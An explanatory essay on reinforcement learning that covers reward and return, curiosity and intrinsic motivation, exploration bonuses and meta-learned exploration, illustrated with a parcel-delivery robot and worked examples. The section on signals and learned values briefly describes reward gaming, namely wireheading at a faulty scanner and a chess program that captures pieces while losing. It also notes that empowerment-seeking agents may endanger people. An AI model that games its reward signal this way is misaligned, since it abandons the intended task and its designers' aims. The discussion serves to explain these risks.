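# Curiosity, Subgoals and a Single Reward in Learning Agents

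## What are the reward, the goals and the values of a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or robot that acts on its surroundings) learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto took up the idea in the late 1970s. *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that they received the 2024 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing.

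Animals and people often explore, play, ask questions and practise skills for no obvious benefit, and researchers have tried since the 1970s to build similar behaviour into machines. An agent that maximises a single reward seems to have no reason to do these things. If it also seeks knowledge, doing so may help it gain reward or compete with that aim, and the agent may end up valuing something its designers never intended.

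### A robot that earns points for parcels

As an example, a robot carries parcels around a town. Its owner gives it a point whenever a customer receives a parcel, and no points at any other time. At each time step, the robot is in some *state* (its position, its battery charge and the parcels on board) and takes an *action*, such as turning left or handing over a parcel. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The points are its *primary reward*, a single number at each step, and its designers built it to maximise the long-run total.

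That total needs a definition, because a robot with no retirement date could go on collecting points for ever. Sutton and Barto (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, call the total the *return* and write it, in its discounted form, as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

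Suppose the robot has one parcel on board and only the next three steps matter. It can deliver the parcel now and then stand idle, for rewards of 1, 0 and 0, or go back to the depot for another parcel and then deliver both, for rewards of 0, 1 and 1. Delivering now has a return of 1 whatever the value of γ. With γ at 0.9, the detour has a higher return, 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. With γ at 0.5, its return is only 0.75, so delivering now is better. The two returns are equal when γ is about 0.62. The town and the rewards are the same in both cases, so the discount factor is itself part of what the robot is trying to achieve.

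The *value function* is the agent's estimate of the return to expect from each state. A robot that has just loaded its second parcel at the depot can expect 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. One step before that, it can expect 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71. The robot gets no reward at the depot itself, so all of the depot's value comes from the deliveries that follow. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes methods in which a rise in predicted return acts as a reward, so that the robot can learn at once that turning towards the depot was a good move. Psychologists call the animal version secondary reinforcement. A sound that regularly comes before food starts to act as a reward, and stops doing so if the food stops coming.

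Many agents also learn a *world model*, which predicts the results of their actions and lets them compare plans without trying each one. In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, Sutton (2022) counts this model among four parts of an agent that researchers in economics, psychology, control theory and artificial intelligence all recognise in some form. The others are the policy, the value function and a perception component that turns raw observations into a state.

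Sutton made a much stronger claim in 2004, now known as the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. The claim is attractive because a sum of rewards can express things that a target state such as "all parcels delivered" cannot, like keeping frozen food cold all day or how much risk a faster route is worth. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the exact conditions under which the claim holds. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the assumptions that the field should loosen.

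### Pleasure, knowledge and construction

Hedonism, curiosity and constructivism give three different pictures of what drives a learner.

Hedonism holds that a creature acts to gain pleasure and avoid pain. Barto's review includes evidence that animals prefer some foods to others even when they are not hungry, and that they work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain. The main rival theory in mid-century psychology was Clark Hull's drive theory, in which an animal acts to remove a deficit such as hunger. A parcel-delivery robot built on Hull's theory would stop once it had met its quota, whereas one that maximises return has no quota. A. Harry Klopf, to whose memory Sutton and Barto dedicated their textbook, argued that organisms strive for a maximum and treat balance as a subgoal, and reinforcement learning followed him. Barto therefore places the field closer to hedonism than to Hull,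 though he notes that its theory contains no reference to feelings. In *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton describes reward as a special part of the agent's sensation, a single number, "which is good".

Curiosity, the drive to know, seems to be an end in itself within an animal's lifetime, rather than a means to other rewards. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and they will cross an electrified grid to reach one. In experiments in 1950, Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any food reward. Most psychologists rejected the explanation a follower of Hull could give, that exploring had become rewarding because it had led to food in the past, just as the depot becomes rewarding for the robot. Barto gives two reasons why they rejected it. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had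 little time to learn such a connection. Also, a learned reward fades unless the original reward keeps following it, but the chance to explore stays rewarding.

Even when animals explore for its own sake, they are selective about what they explore. In 1957, William Dember and colleagues put rats in a figure-eight runway with plainer walls on one loop and more complex ones on the other. Rats that at first preferred the plainer loop later spent most of their time in the complex one, and few shifted the other way. Dember concluded that animals prefer things slightly more complex than what they are used to, and that the preferred level rises as they learn. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) reports a related view from cognitive science, that the speed at which uncertainty shrinks motivates people more than the uncertainty itself.

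Constructivism concerns the origin of concepts. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that infants construct even a notion as basic as "object" through their own actions. They do this with schemas, which are repeatable patterns of action such as grasping what one sees. Johnston (2023) explains in *The Construction of Reality in an AI* that a child assimilates a new experience by fitting it into an existing schema, and accommodates an experience that does not fit by altering a schema or making a new one. Drescher (1980) notes in *Suggestions for Genetic A.I.* that infants also use their earliest schemas when nothing calls for them, as if for play or practice.

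Gary Drescher, then at MIT, turned Piaget's theory into a working program, described in the book *Made-Up Minds* (1991). Ramstad (1993), in *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*, rebuilt the program from the published description and explains how it works. A simulated robot with one hand and a movable gaze occupies a grid of seven by seven squares. It has ten actions and about 140 on/off sensors, and it starts with no information about which actions affect which sensors. The program stores its knowledge as schemas, each made up of a context, an action and a result. At first, the schema for "grasp" has no context or result. The program's statistics show that "holding something" follows a grasp more often than it follows other actions, so the program adds a schema with that result. Further statistics show that the result is more reliable when something is touching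 the robot's fingers, so the program adds a schema with that context too.

The program also uses the same statistics to form new concepts. Looking at a certain spot reveals an object only about a quarter of the time, because the object moves among four positions. But once a look finds the object, further looks also find it until it moves. When the program detects this pattern, it creates a new on/off item that means, roughly, "a look at that spot would find the object". The item can stay on while the robot looks elsewhere. None of the original sensors provides that information. The item is a crude version of the idea that things exist while out of sight.

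Drescher's program alternated between pursuing high-value states and experimenting with schemas it had recently made. Ramstad left value out, had the robot pick its actions at random, and still confirmed Drescher's results. This kind of concept-building therefore doesn't need reward, though it does need varied experience. Random movement provides that experience easily on 49 squares but would provide it very slowly in a town.

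The three pictures are compatible. A robot could maximise the number of parcels it delivers, be drawn to unfamiliar streets, and learn for itself what a one-way street is. It is harder to say how the three fit together in one agent.

### Intrinsic motivation enters the mathematics

Psychologists distinguish extrinsic motivation, doing something for an outside reward such as a prize or a grade, from intrinsic motivation, doing it because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Reinforcement learning at first seems to allow only extrinsic motivation, because the field's usual diagram shows reward coming from a "critic" in the agent's environment.

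In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) noted that an animal's critic is in its head, so the learning agent should correspond to one component of the animal, not the whole animal. They redrew the diagram with a larger box, the "organism", around both the agent and an internal environment that contains the critic. Such a critic can reward surprise as readily as food. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already argued in 1991 that the mechanisms of ordinary goal-directed learning could also produce curiosity. The 2004 paper used intrinsic reward to build up a set of reusable skills.

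The test took place in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The designers decided in advance that changes in light and sound would count as interesting events. When such an event first occurred, the agent began to learn a skill for bringing it about, called an *option*, along with a model that predicted the event. The intrinsic reward for the event was a constant multiplied by one minus the model's predicted probability of the event. An event with a predicted probability of 0.1 produced 90% of the maximum reward, and one with a probability of 0.95 produced 5%. As the agent practised, its predictions improved, the reward shrank, and the agent moved on to something else.

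The agent learned to work the light first and to make the monkey cry out last, since the monkey cries out only if the room is dark, the music is on and the bell rings. It kept flicking the light switch long after this had stopped being surprising, because switching the light, at first a goal in itself, had become a means to the harder events. Chentanez and colleagues then offered an extrinsic reward for the monkey's cry alone, which takes a sequence of 14 actions to produce. Averaged over 100 repetitions, an agent with intrinsic reward learned the task much faster than one without it. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of curiosity, because the events that the designers had marked as interesting were also the steps of the task.

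The word "intrinsic" has since caused some confusion. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that computer scientists and psychologists use "intrinsic reward" differently. In computing, it means reward that the agent's own learning algorithm generates, regardless of the task's reward. Extrinsic reward is part of the problem, and the algorithm's designer cannot change it. This distinction is hard to make in animals because every reward signal arises inside the body. Barto came to think that intrinsic and extrinsic reward lie on a continuum, and supports this with simulations by Satinder Singh and colleagues, who searched for the reward functions that would make learning agents fittest by a separate, evolutionary measure. Functions that also rewarded activities such as exploration could beat those that rewarded only the necessities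 of survival. Barto places eating near one end of the continuum, because it contributes directly and reliably to evolutionary success, and play near the other. An animal can therefore explore for the sake of exploring, even though evolution favored its curiosity for aiding survival and reproduction.

### Signal, subgoals and learned values

When people say what an agent "wants", they often don't distinguish between the reward signal that trains it, the subgoals it works on and the values it ends up with.

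Barto, following the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, uses "reward" for the object or event and "reward signal" for what indicates it. The agent is trained only on the signal, which is a number. For the robot, the reward is a parcel in a customer's hands, and the reward signal is the point that a scanner at the door sends when the parcel passes. A faulty scanner could send the point when there is no parcel.

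Subgoals are intermediate goals, such as reaching the depot, charging the battery or opening a stiff gate. The designer can set them, or the agent can set its own. Subgoals change which parts of a situation matter to the learner. A robot looking for a charger can treat a customer's door as part of the wall. Molinaro (2023) reviews findings that a person's current goal similarly shapes what counts as a relevant state, an available action or a good outcome. Rewarding subgoals directly is risky. *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, a set of online study notes, gives the example of a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces and may learn to capture them even if it loses the game.

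Learned values are what the trained agent pursues. They differ from the value function, which estimates future reward and can be wrong. Suppose every customer in the training town has a porch light, and the robot learns to head for porch lights. It earns as many points there as a robot that heads for customers. In a town where empty houses also have porch lights, the first robot may go to empty houses while the second still goes to customers, even though both trained on the same reward.

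A reader's comment on *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, describes two ways to picture the result of such training. The agent may learn explicitly what reward looks like and plan to get it. Or training may leave it with a collection of "pulls and aversions" that it need not understand and that need not add up to coherent behaviour in new situations. At the faulty scanner, an agent that plans to get reward would stay and collect points, while one with a trained pull towards customers would carry on with its round. Staying would be a case of *wireheading*, which means obtaining reward by tampering with the signal. The commenter did not know which picture would fit a more capable AI.

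### Where curiosity can sit

A designer can put curiosity into the reward. The robot then earns a point per parcel plus an *exploration bonus*, which is an intrinsic reward multiplied by a weight β. If an unfamiliar street has an intrinsic reward of 1 and β is 0.2, exploring five such streets is worth as much as delivering one parcel, ignoring discounting. This robot will explore a street even when that doesn't help it deliver parcels, and β determines how many deliveries it will give up to do so.

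Curiosity can also take the form of *subtasks*, smaller problems that the robot learns to solve alongside its main work, each with its own measure of success. It might learn to predict the traffic on a bridge or to open any gate in town, while its main policy is still measured only by parcels. Sutton concedes that the four-part model of the agent has no place for curiosity or intrinsic motivation, and he names subtasks that the agent sets for itself as an underrated source of abstract concepts. The playroom agent combined subtasks with an intrinsic reward bonus, which influenced what it did from moment to moment but never entered the value functions of the skills it was learning.

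Alternatively, the designer can add no novelty bonus and leave curiosity to the agent's strategy. The robot then tries an unknown street because it might be a short cut, which would make deliveries faster for months. David Silver and colleagues defend a general version of this idea in *Reward is enough* (2021), where a squirrel's many abilities all serve a single reward, such as a full stomach. For such an agent, exploration is an *instrumental goal*, pursued because it leads to something else. For the robot with the bonus, novelty is part of the reward it tries to maximise. On their first morning in a new town, both robots might turn into the same unknown street, and an observer could not tell them apart. Their behaviour would differ later, when no remaining street could shorten the round, because only the robot with the bonus would still have a reason to visit the dead ends.

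## Why would an agent that wants only reward explore at all?

The parcel robot might try an unknown street because it could be a short cut. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how good the known routes are and how long the robot will keep delivering.

### Two levers

Suppose an agent faces two levers. It knows that the first gives a reward of 0.6 per pull. The second gives either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, and the agent considers the two cases equally likely.

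With one pull left, the known lever is better, because the unknown one pays only 0.5 on average. With two pulls left, the agent should try the unknown lever first. Half the time it gets 1, pulls the same lever again and finishes with 2. The other half it gets 0, returns to the known lever and finishes with 0.6. The average is 1.3, against 1.2 for pulling the known lever twice. With n pulls left, the totals are:

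- known lever throughout: 0.6n
- unknown lever first: ½ × n + ½ × 0.6(n − 1) = 0.8n − 0.3

Exploring is therefore better by 0.2n − 0.3, or 1.7 for ten pulls. The first pull earns 0.5 on average instead of 0.6, a loss of 0.1. Each later pull earns 0.8 on average instead of 0.6, because by then the agent knows which lever is better. The total gain from the later pulls, 0.2(n − 1), is the *value of information*, the extra reward an agent can expect from choosing with the answer instead of without it. Exploring is worthwhile when this value exceeds the reward lost in finding the answer.

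The agent gets no reward for knowledge itself. If the known lever paid 1, the unknown one could never beat it, and the value of information would be zero however uncertain the agent was. The value also falls to zero after the first pull of the unknown lever, because that pull reveals what the lever pays. If the pulls never run out and the agent discounts later rewards by γ, trying the unknown lever is better only when the agent is patient enough that γ is above one third.

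### Planning over future beliefs

The agent learns less from a single pull if the lever pays at random. Suppose the second lever pays 1 with some fixed probability, and the agent considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. A win raises its estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, and a loss lowers it to 1/3. To choose its first pull, the agent has to work out what it would believe and do after each possible sequence of results, up to the last pull. Exploring is now worthwhile only if more pulls remain. With three pulls left, the known lever is still slightly better (an expected total of 1.8 against about 1.78), but with four, the unknown lever is better (about 2.43 against 2.4).

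An agent that carries out this calculation in full is *Bayes-optimal*. It starts with a probability for every way the world might be, and treats its beliefs as part of its state, alongside things like position and battery charge. It then picks the action with the highest expected return, including the reward it expects to gain later from what the action teaches it, so it needs no separate rule for when to explore. Given its starting beliefs, no other policy has a higher expected return.

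The calculation soon becomes too large to do. Suppose the robot's town has 20 streets, each permanently open or closed, and the robot must visit a street to find out which. For each street, the robot either knows it is open, knows it is closed, or doesn't know. That makes 3²⁰ possible states of knowledge, about 3.5 billion, for every position the robot could be in. With 100 streets there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

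Designers therefore use rules that need less computation. An *ε-greedy* agent usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. *Upper confidence bound* methods favour actions the agent has seldom tried. In *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws one possible world at random from its beliefs and acts as if that world were real. All three do well with levers, where every pull gives some evidence about the payout.

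Random actions work much less well when reward is rare. If a robot earns its first point only after 20 correct turns in a row, with two choices at each turn, random turning succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until the first success, every route looks equally worthless, so a greedy rule has no basis for choosing between them. The other two rules can search more systematically, but in a large world the agent has to judge which situations count as new, or keep a workable set of possible worlds to draw from. Many designers instead add an exploration bonus, which changes what the agent maximises.

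### "Reward is enough" and its critics

*Reward is enough*, by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, argues that an agent could acquire its abilities without such additions. The paper defines knowledge as any information inside the agent, including the parameters it uses to choose actions. Some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has had time to learn. But an early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might have had to hunt, farm, or face locusts or war. An agent can't hold all the knowledge needed for every possible life, so it has to learn what its own life requires. A reward maximiser in a rich world would therefore learn a great deal without any reward for learning.

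The four researchers discuss knowledge at length but give exploration no section of its own, though their argument easily extends to it. Their examples of perception include hitting a nut with a rock to see if it will break, and turning one's head to check for a predator, which takes time and energy. As in the lever problem, the agent gives up a little now for information that may bring more reward later. They also imagine an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles. To do this really well, it might have to study the tides, persuade people to help and invent new tools.

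The hypothesis describes what a good reward maximiser would do, but not how an agent becomes one. The researchers do not guarantee how much experience that takes, and they accept that learning will fail in some environments.

Stephen Hanson, a psychologist at Rutgers University, questioned Sutton about the paper in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Hanson thought it should have explained how an agent builds internal models. Sutton replied that reward is enough to specify the problem but not a method for solving it. An agent needs a model to get reward, so pursuing reward leads it to build one. Hanson also said that singing and dancing seem to have no reward, and that it has long been hard to identify the reward when a child learns grammar. Sutton answered with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from wins and losses alone and still arrived at subtle notions such as king safety.

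Hanson's last example was the "free food effect". Animals that press a lever for food will leave a free bowl of food alone, and if the lever locks, they eat a little from the bowl and then go back to check the lever. Sutton conceded that people's rewards probably include intrinsic motivation, and that people value understanding the world separately from food and drink. If evolution built the wish to understand into the human reward, human curiosity is poor evidence that curiosity will arise from a reward without that wish. Chess is better evidence, but a chess program gets a clear result at the end of every game, and many real tasks don't give clear results so regularly.

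### Soares on curiosity without a drive

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, wrote *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* against the idea that any capable AI must be curious as people are. Soares thinks people run together three things:

- curiosity as something people enjoy and value for its own sake
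- curiosity as a drive that evolution used to produce useful behaviour
- the behaviour itself, such as noticing a surprise and investigating until one can explain it

A capable agent probably needs to explore, but that doesn't show that it needs a drive to explore, much less that it will value discovery as an end. Soares makes the same point about survival. An AI fetching coffee can avoid walking in front of trucks because being hit would stop it from getting the coffee, without any fear of death. Soares allows that an AI might develop something vaguely like a human drive, and denies only that the drive's usefulness proves it will.

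Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop the argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an agent can learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating, even if nobody can calculate the benefit of looking into a particular patch of odd soil that might hide treasure. The agent could then always investigate a strange squawk in the bathroom, but investigate discoloured soil only when doing so takes little effort. They see no reason for such an agent to give itself a love of discovery as well, just as a driver would have no reason to want a drug that made opening car doors delightful. The agent might even replace an existing curiosity drive with a more efficient calculation.

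An agent that wants only reward would also stop exploring. In one example, an AI that wants tasty cheesecake uses up a whole galaxy trying every plausible kind, then turns all the other galaxies into the best one it found. This is the best policy for that AI, though a person would find it unbearably dull.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for a different purpose. They want researchers to call a language-model agent curious only if, among other conditions, it chooses actions partly by how much it expects them to improve its predictions. An agent whose choices depend entirely on task reward doesn't qualify, however much it explores. The lever agent is a borderline case because it seeks out an informative pull, but only when the information will earn it reward.

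One reader of Soares's post accepted that a superintelligence could arrive at curious behaviour by planning, but asked, "how do you get there?" An agent has to be fairly capable before it can recognise that exploring is useful, and a curiosity drive is an effective way to become capable. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also thinks a curiosity drive is needed, but expects it to be harmful.

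Another commenter on the post argued that reward alone will produce curiosity only in some conditions. The world must be unpredictable, but not completely, and the agent must be able to remember what it finds, use it, and live long enough to make up for the reward it lost by exploring. Machines can also avoid some of that loss. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it, whereas a robot cat could start with a trained network. A large fleet of robots could even explore without any one of them being curious, if each robot stubbornly acted on one guess about the world and the fleet learned from the guesses that succeeded.

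### Learning to explore from reward alone

*Meta-reinforcement learning* lets researchers test whether reward can teach an agent to explore. They train an agent on many related tasks, such as thousands of different sets of levers, and give it several attempts at each. The agent remembers its earlier attempts, and training usually increases the total reward over all of them. On a new task, the trained agent's network stays fixed and it adapts only through memory, so it must already have learned a general way of exploring. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an early success with levers whose rewards depended on one another. The agent learned the best strategy, which was to make one exploratory pull that gave no reward and then only exploit.

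Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, asked what such learning requires. They trained a small language model purely to predict and maximise reward, with no exploration bonus, and tested it on sets of three levers. A score of 0 matches random choice, and 1 matches an agent that already knows the best lever. When each set stayed the same for 30 rounds on average, the model scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling and 0.50 for an ε-greedy agent. When the levers changed after every round, its score fell to 0.04, indistinguishable from chance. Cutting its memory from 1,024 tokens (the small units in which the model reads its history) to 32 had the same effect. These results fit the idea that information has value only if the agent can remember it and use it later.

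Rentschler and Roberts also trained a version to value only the current round, which should remove any reason to explore for later benefit, but it still explored the levers. They suggest that its predictions varied roughly at random while it was uncertain, so it behaved much like a Thompson sampler. In a small maze, where planning ahead matters more, the same change cut the score from 0.67 to 0.41. Their experiments only partly explain why an agent that wants only reward would explore, because all the training data came from random actions. The model learned an exploring strategy from reward, but it didn't have to find the useful experiences itself.

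The lever example shows why finding them can be hard. Suppose an agent has tried the unknown lever, and on each later pull it picks the better lever with probability q. A later pull then earns 0.3 + 0.5q on average, which beats the known lever's 0.6 only if q is above 0.6. A beginner picks at random, so its q is 0.5 and it earns 0.55. Exploring lowers this agent's expected reward however many pulls remain, so training will teach it to stop. It then gets no practice at using what it discovers. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*.

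In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) produced the failure with a similar set of levers. One always paid 0.5, and the others paid 0 on average, though the best of them paid more than 0.5. In four of five training runs with RL², an early meta-learning method that maximises total reward, the agent learned to pull only the sure lever, earning 50 points in 100 pulls. When the sure lever paid 0 instead, so that exploring sacrificed no reward, RL² learned to explore well. In a harder test, a maze where treasures and traps looked alike, RL² agents learned to spin on the spot.

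Norman and Clune's own method trains two policies. One tries to earn as much as possible in a single attempt, using what earlier exploration has found. The other only explores, and gets credit when the first policy's next attempt beats the earlier ones. The agent's lack of skill early in training therefore no longer counts against exploring. After training, the agent explores for a fixed number of attempts and then exploits. It averaged about 128 points on the levers, slightly more than Thompson sampling, and 0.47 in the maze, where perfect play would earn at most 0.64. However, the exploring policy ignores penalties, and Norman and Clune warn that a kitchen robot trained this way might try dangerous actions.

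The reader's objection is therefore right about some training methods, because maximising total reward can fail to produce an agent that explores, even where exploring is the best way to earn reward. The objection is weaker against Soares's claim, because Norman and Clune's exploring policy gets credit only for higher task reward afterwards, not for novelty or knowledge as such.

### Language models that give up a good first try

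Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper (a game of hidden mines) and Webshop (simulated online shopping). The model had up to three attempts at each task and wrote a reflection after each failure. An action in the first attempt also earned credit for later success, multiplied by 0.6 if the success came in the second attempt and by 0.36 if it came in the third. The table compares the model's success rates with those of the best model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which learned from separate attempts.

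| Task | First attempt, ordinary training | First attempt, meta-training | Within three attempts, ordinary training | Within three attempts, meta-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, the meta-trained model does worse at first but much better by the third attempt, like an agent that tries the unknown lever first. It also does better on kinds of household task missing from its training, succeeding at 81% of tasks that involve cooling an object, compared with 58% for ordinary training.

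Some of the improvement probably comes from learning from mistakes rather than from exploring. Sokoban shows the player the whole board, so nothing is hidden, but removing the written reflections still lowered the success rate there to 34.8%, below that of ordinary training. Training with this method also took about twice as long. Two papers extend the approach. *MAGE* (2026) trains language models against a pool of opponents over several games, and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) trains search agents to look widely at first and later use what they have found.

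Language models also bring habits from their earlier training on text. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that informative lever names made the models explore less, which helped when the names matched the payments and badly hurt performance when they didn't. The models also explored much more when rewards were negative than when they were equivalent but positive. An agent that calculated the value of information would not do this. Subtracting 1 from every payment in the two-lever problem turns 0.6 into −0.4, and 1 or 0 into 0 or −1, but trying the unknown lever first is still better by 0.2n − 0.3.

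## What happens when curiosity is paid as extra reward?

A designer who doesn't want to rely on the primary reward to teach exploration can add an exploration bonus. At each step the agent then receives

rₜ = eₜ + βiₜ

Here eₜ is the primary reward, iₜ is the intrinsic reward and β is its weight. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues write the sum this way in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021). Most designers tune a fixed β by hand, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

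The agent maximises the return from the sum of the primary reward and the curiosity bonus, and the best policy for that sum may be a poor one for the primary reward alone. Some bonuses have a special form that leaves the best policy unchanged, but the common ones are not guaranteed to do so.

### A junction with a screen

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 stands at a junction. One way leads to a task that gives a primary reward of 1 per step forever, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The other way leads to a screen. Watching it takes one step, earns no primary reward and returns the agent to the junction.

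If the screen always gives an intrinsic reward of 2, watching once and then starting the task is worth 2β + 0.9 × 10, or 2β + 9. That is more than the 10 the agent would get by starting immediately when β is above 0.5. After watching, the agent faces the same choice, so it watches again and never leaves. With β at 0.6, it gets a return of 12 from the screen and no primary reward. With β at 0.4, it goes straight to the task. No value of β gives it a reason to watch for a while and then start the task.

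Now suppose that the screen's reward halves with each viewing, from 2 to 1 to 0.5 and so on, and that β is 1. Each viewing delays the task by one step, which loses the agent 1 unit of reward. The first viewing gives 2, so it is worth the delay. The second gives 1, so the agent is indifferent, and the third gives too little. The agent therefore leaves after one or two viewings and works on the task for ever. A larger β only makes it stay longer, whereas a bonus that did not fade could keep it from the task permanently. With the fading bonus, the agent watches 5 times if β is 10 and 11 times if β is 1,000.

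How long the agent watches also depends on how fast its interest fades. If the nth viewing gives 2/√n instead, an agent with β = 10 watches about 400 times, and one with β = 1,000 watches about 4 million times. If new screens keep appearing, the agent may never start the task, even if its interest in each one fades quickly.

### Five kinds of intrinsic reward

Most intrinsic rewards fall into five kinds, which fade under different conditions. The tutorial survey *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) covers all five.

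The simplest kind uses *visit counts*. A common formula is

i = 1/√n(s)

where n(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s. The parcel robot would get 1 for its first trip down a street, 0.5 for its fourth and 0.1 for its hundredth. Counting fails if the robot sees through a camera, because it almost never receives exactly the same image twice. Researchers then use *pseudo-counts*, which estimate how familiar an image is from its similarity to earlier ones.

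*Prediction error* is the squared distance between the state that the agent's world model predicted, ŝₜ₊₁, and the state that followed:

i = ‖ŝₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁‖²

*A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) used this prediction error directly as a reward. The error usually shrinks in places the agent knows well, so the agent goes elsewhere. But suppose the robot passes a lamp that shows red or green at random, with equal probability, and the robot records green as 1 and red as 0. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 every time. The robot can keep collecting this reward from the lamp forever, although it has nothing left to learn there.

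*Learning progress* avoids the problem by rewarding improvement:

i = error before learning − error after learning

This was also Schmidhuber's idea. The agent in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) looks for situations in which it expects to learn something. If the robot at first gives green a probability of 0.9, its average squared error at the lamp is 0.41. The error falls to 0.25 as the robot learns that the colours are equally likely, so the robot earns a total reward of 0.16 from the lamp and nothing after that. Schmidhuber tested the idea in a small artificial world with random events, where the agent could outperform earlier systems that trained their world models through methods such as random search. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) extended the idea from prediction to compression, treating data as interesting while the observer is still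 finding shorter ways to describe them.

*Information gain* measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs:

i = Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w)/q(w)]

The sum covers every way w the world might be, with probability q(w) before the observation and p(w) after it. A robot that considers a street equally likely to be open or closed gains 1 bit by finding out, and nothing by checking again if the street never changes. It also learns nothing about the world's fixed properties by watching a lamp it already knows to be random. But Belikov points out that the gain depends on what the agent is trying to learn. If the result of each throw of a fair die counts as a new unknown fact, the agent gains log₂ 6 bits, or about 2.6, from every throw, however often it throws the die.

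*Empowerment* measures the agent's control over future states:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here I is the *mutual information* between the action A and the next state S′, which is how much the result reveals about the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could mix its actions. On an open grid, where four moves lead to four different squares, empowerment is 2 bits. If every action had the same result, it would be zero. Static on a screen adds nothing to empowerment, because the agent can't control it. A switch with many settings adds a lot, and the reward doesn't fade with use, so the agent may stay at the switch. Belikov calls this failure "camping on a toy", and gives the related example of a robot that fills a notebook with random symbols. An agent that seeks control may also be dangerous to people.

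### Curiosity without a score

Learning progress was hard to compute for camera images, so many researchers returned to prediction error. Predicting every pixel also causes problems, because leaves moving in the wind stay unpredictable however long the agent watches them. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with two networks. The first takes two successive images and predicts which action the agent took between them. This trains it to extract features that the agent's actions affect, and the leaves don't help it predict the action. The second network predicts the next set of features from the current features and the action, and its error is the intrinsic reward.

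They tested the method in VizDoom, a 3D game, using a maze of nine rooms. The agent got a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. From a starting point 270 steps away by the best route, the agent without curiosity scored 0% and the curious agent scored 100%. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of runs and the agent without curiosity never did, though each method had only three runs. With white noise over 40% of the image, the curious agent still scored 100% from the nearer start, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse. Agents that received random numbers in place of the curiosity reward never reached the vest, so the benefit did not come just from having more reward.

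Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward. It got through more than 30% of the first level, and learned to kill or dodge enemies because dying kept it from seeing new parts of the game. It got stuck at a pit 38% of the way through, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to clear.

The same agent did fairly well when moved to the third level without further training, with an average distance score of 319. More training there, again on curiosity alone, lowered its score to 98. The agent could not get past a certain point, and almost everything before that point was familiar, so the reward disappeared and its policy slowly degenerated. Unlike the agent at the junction, the Mario agent had no task to turn to once its bonus faded.

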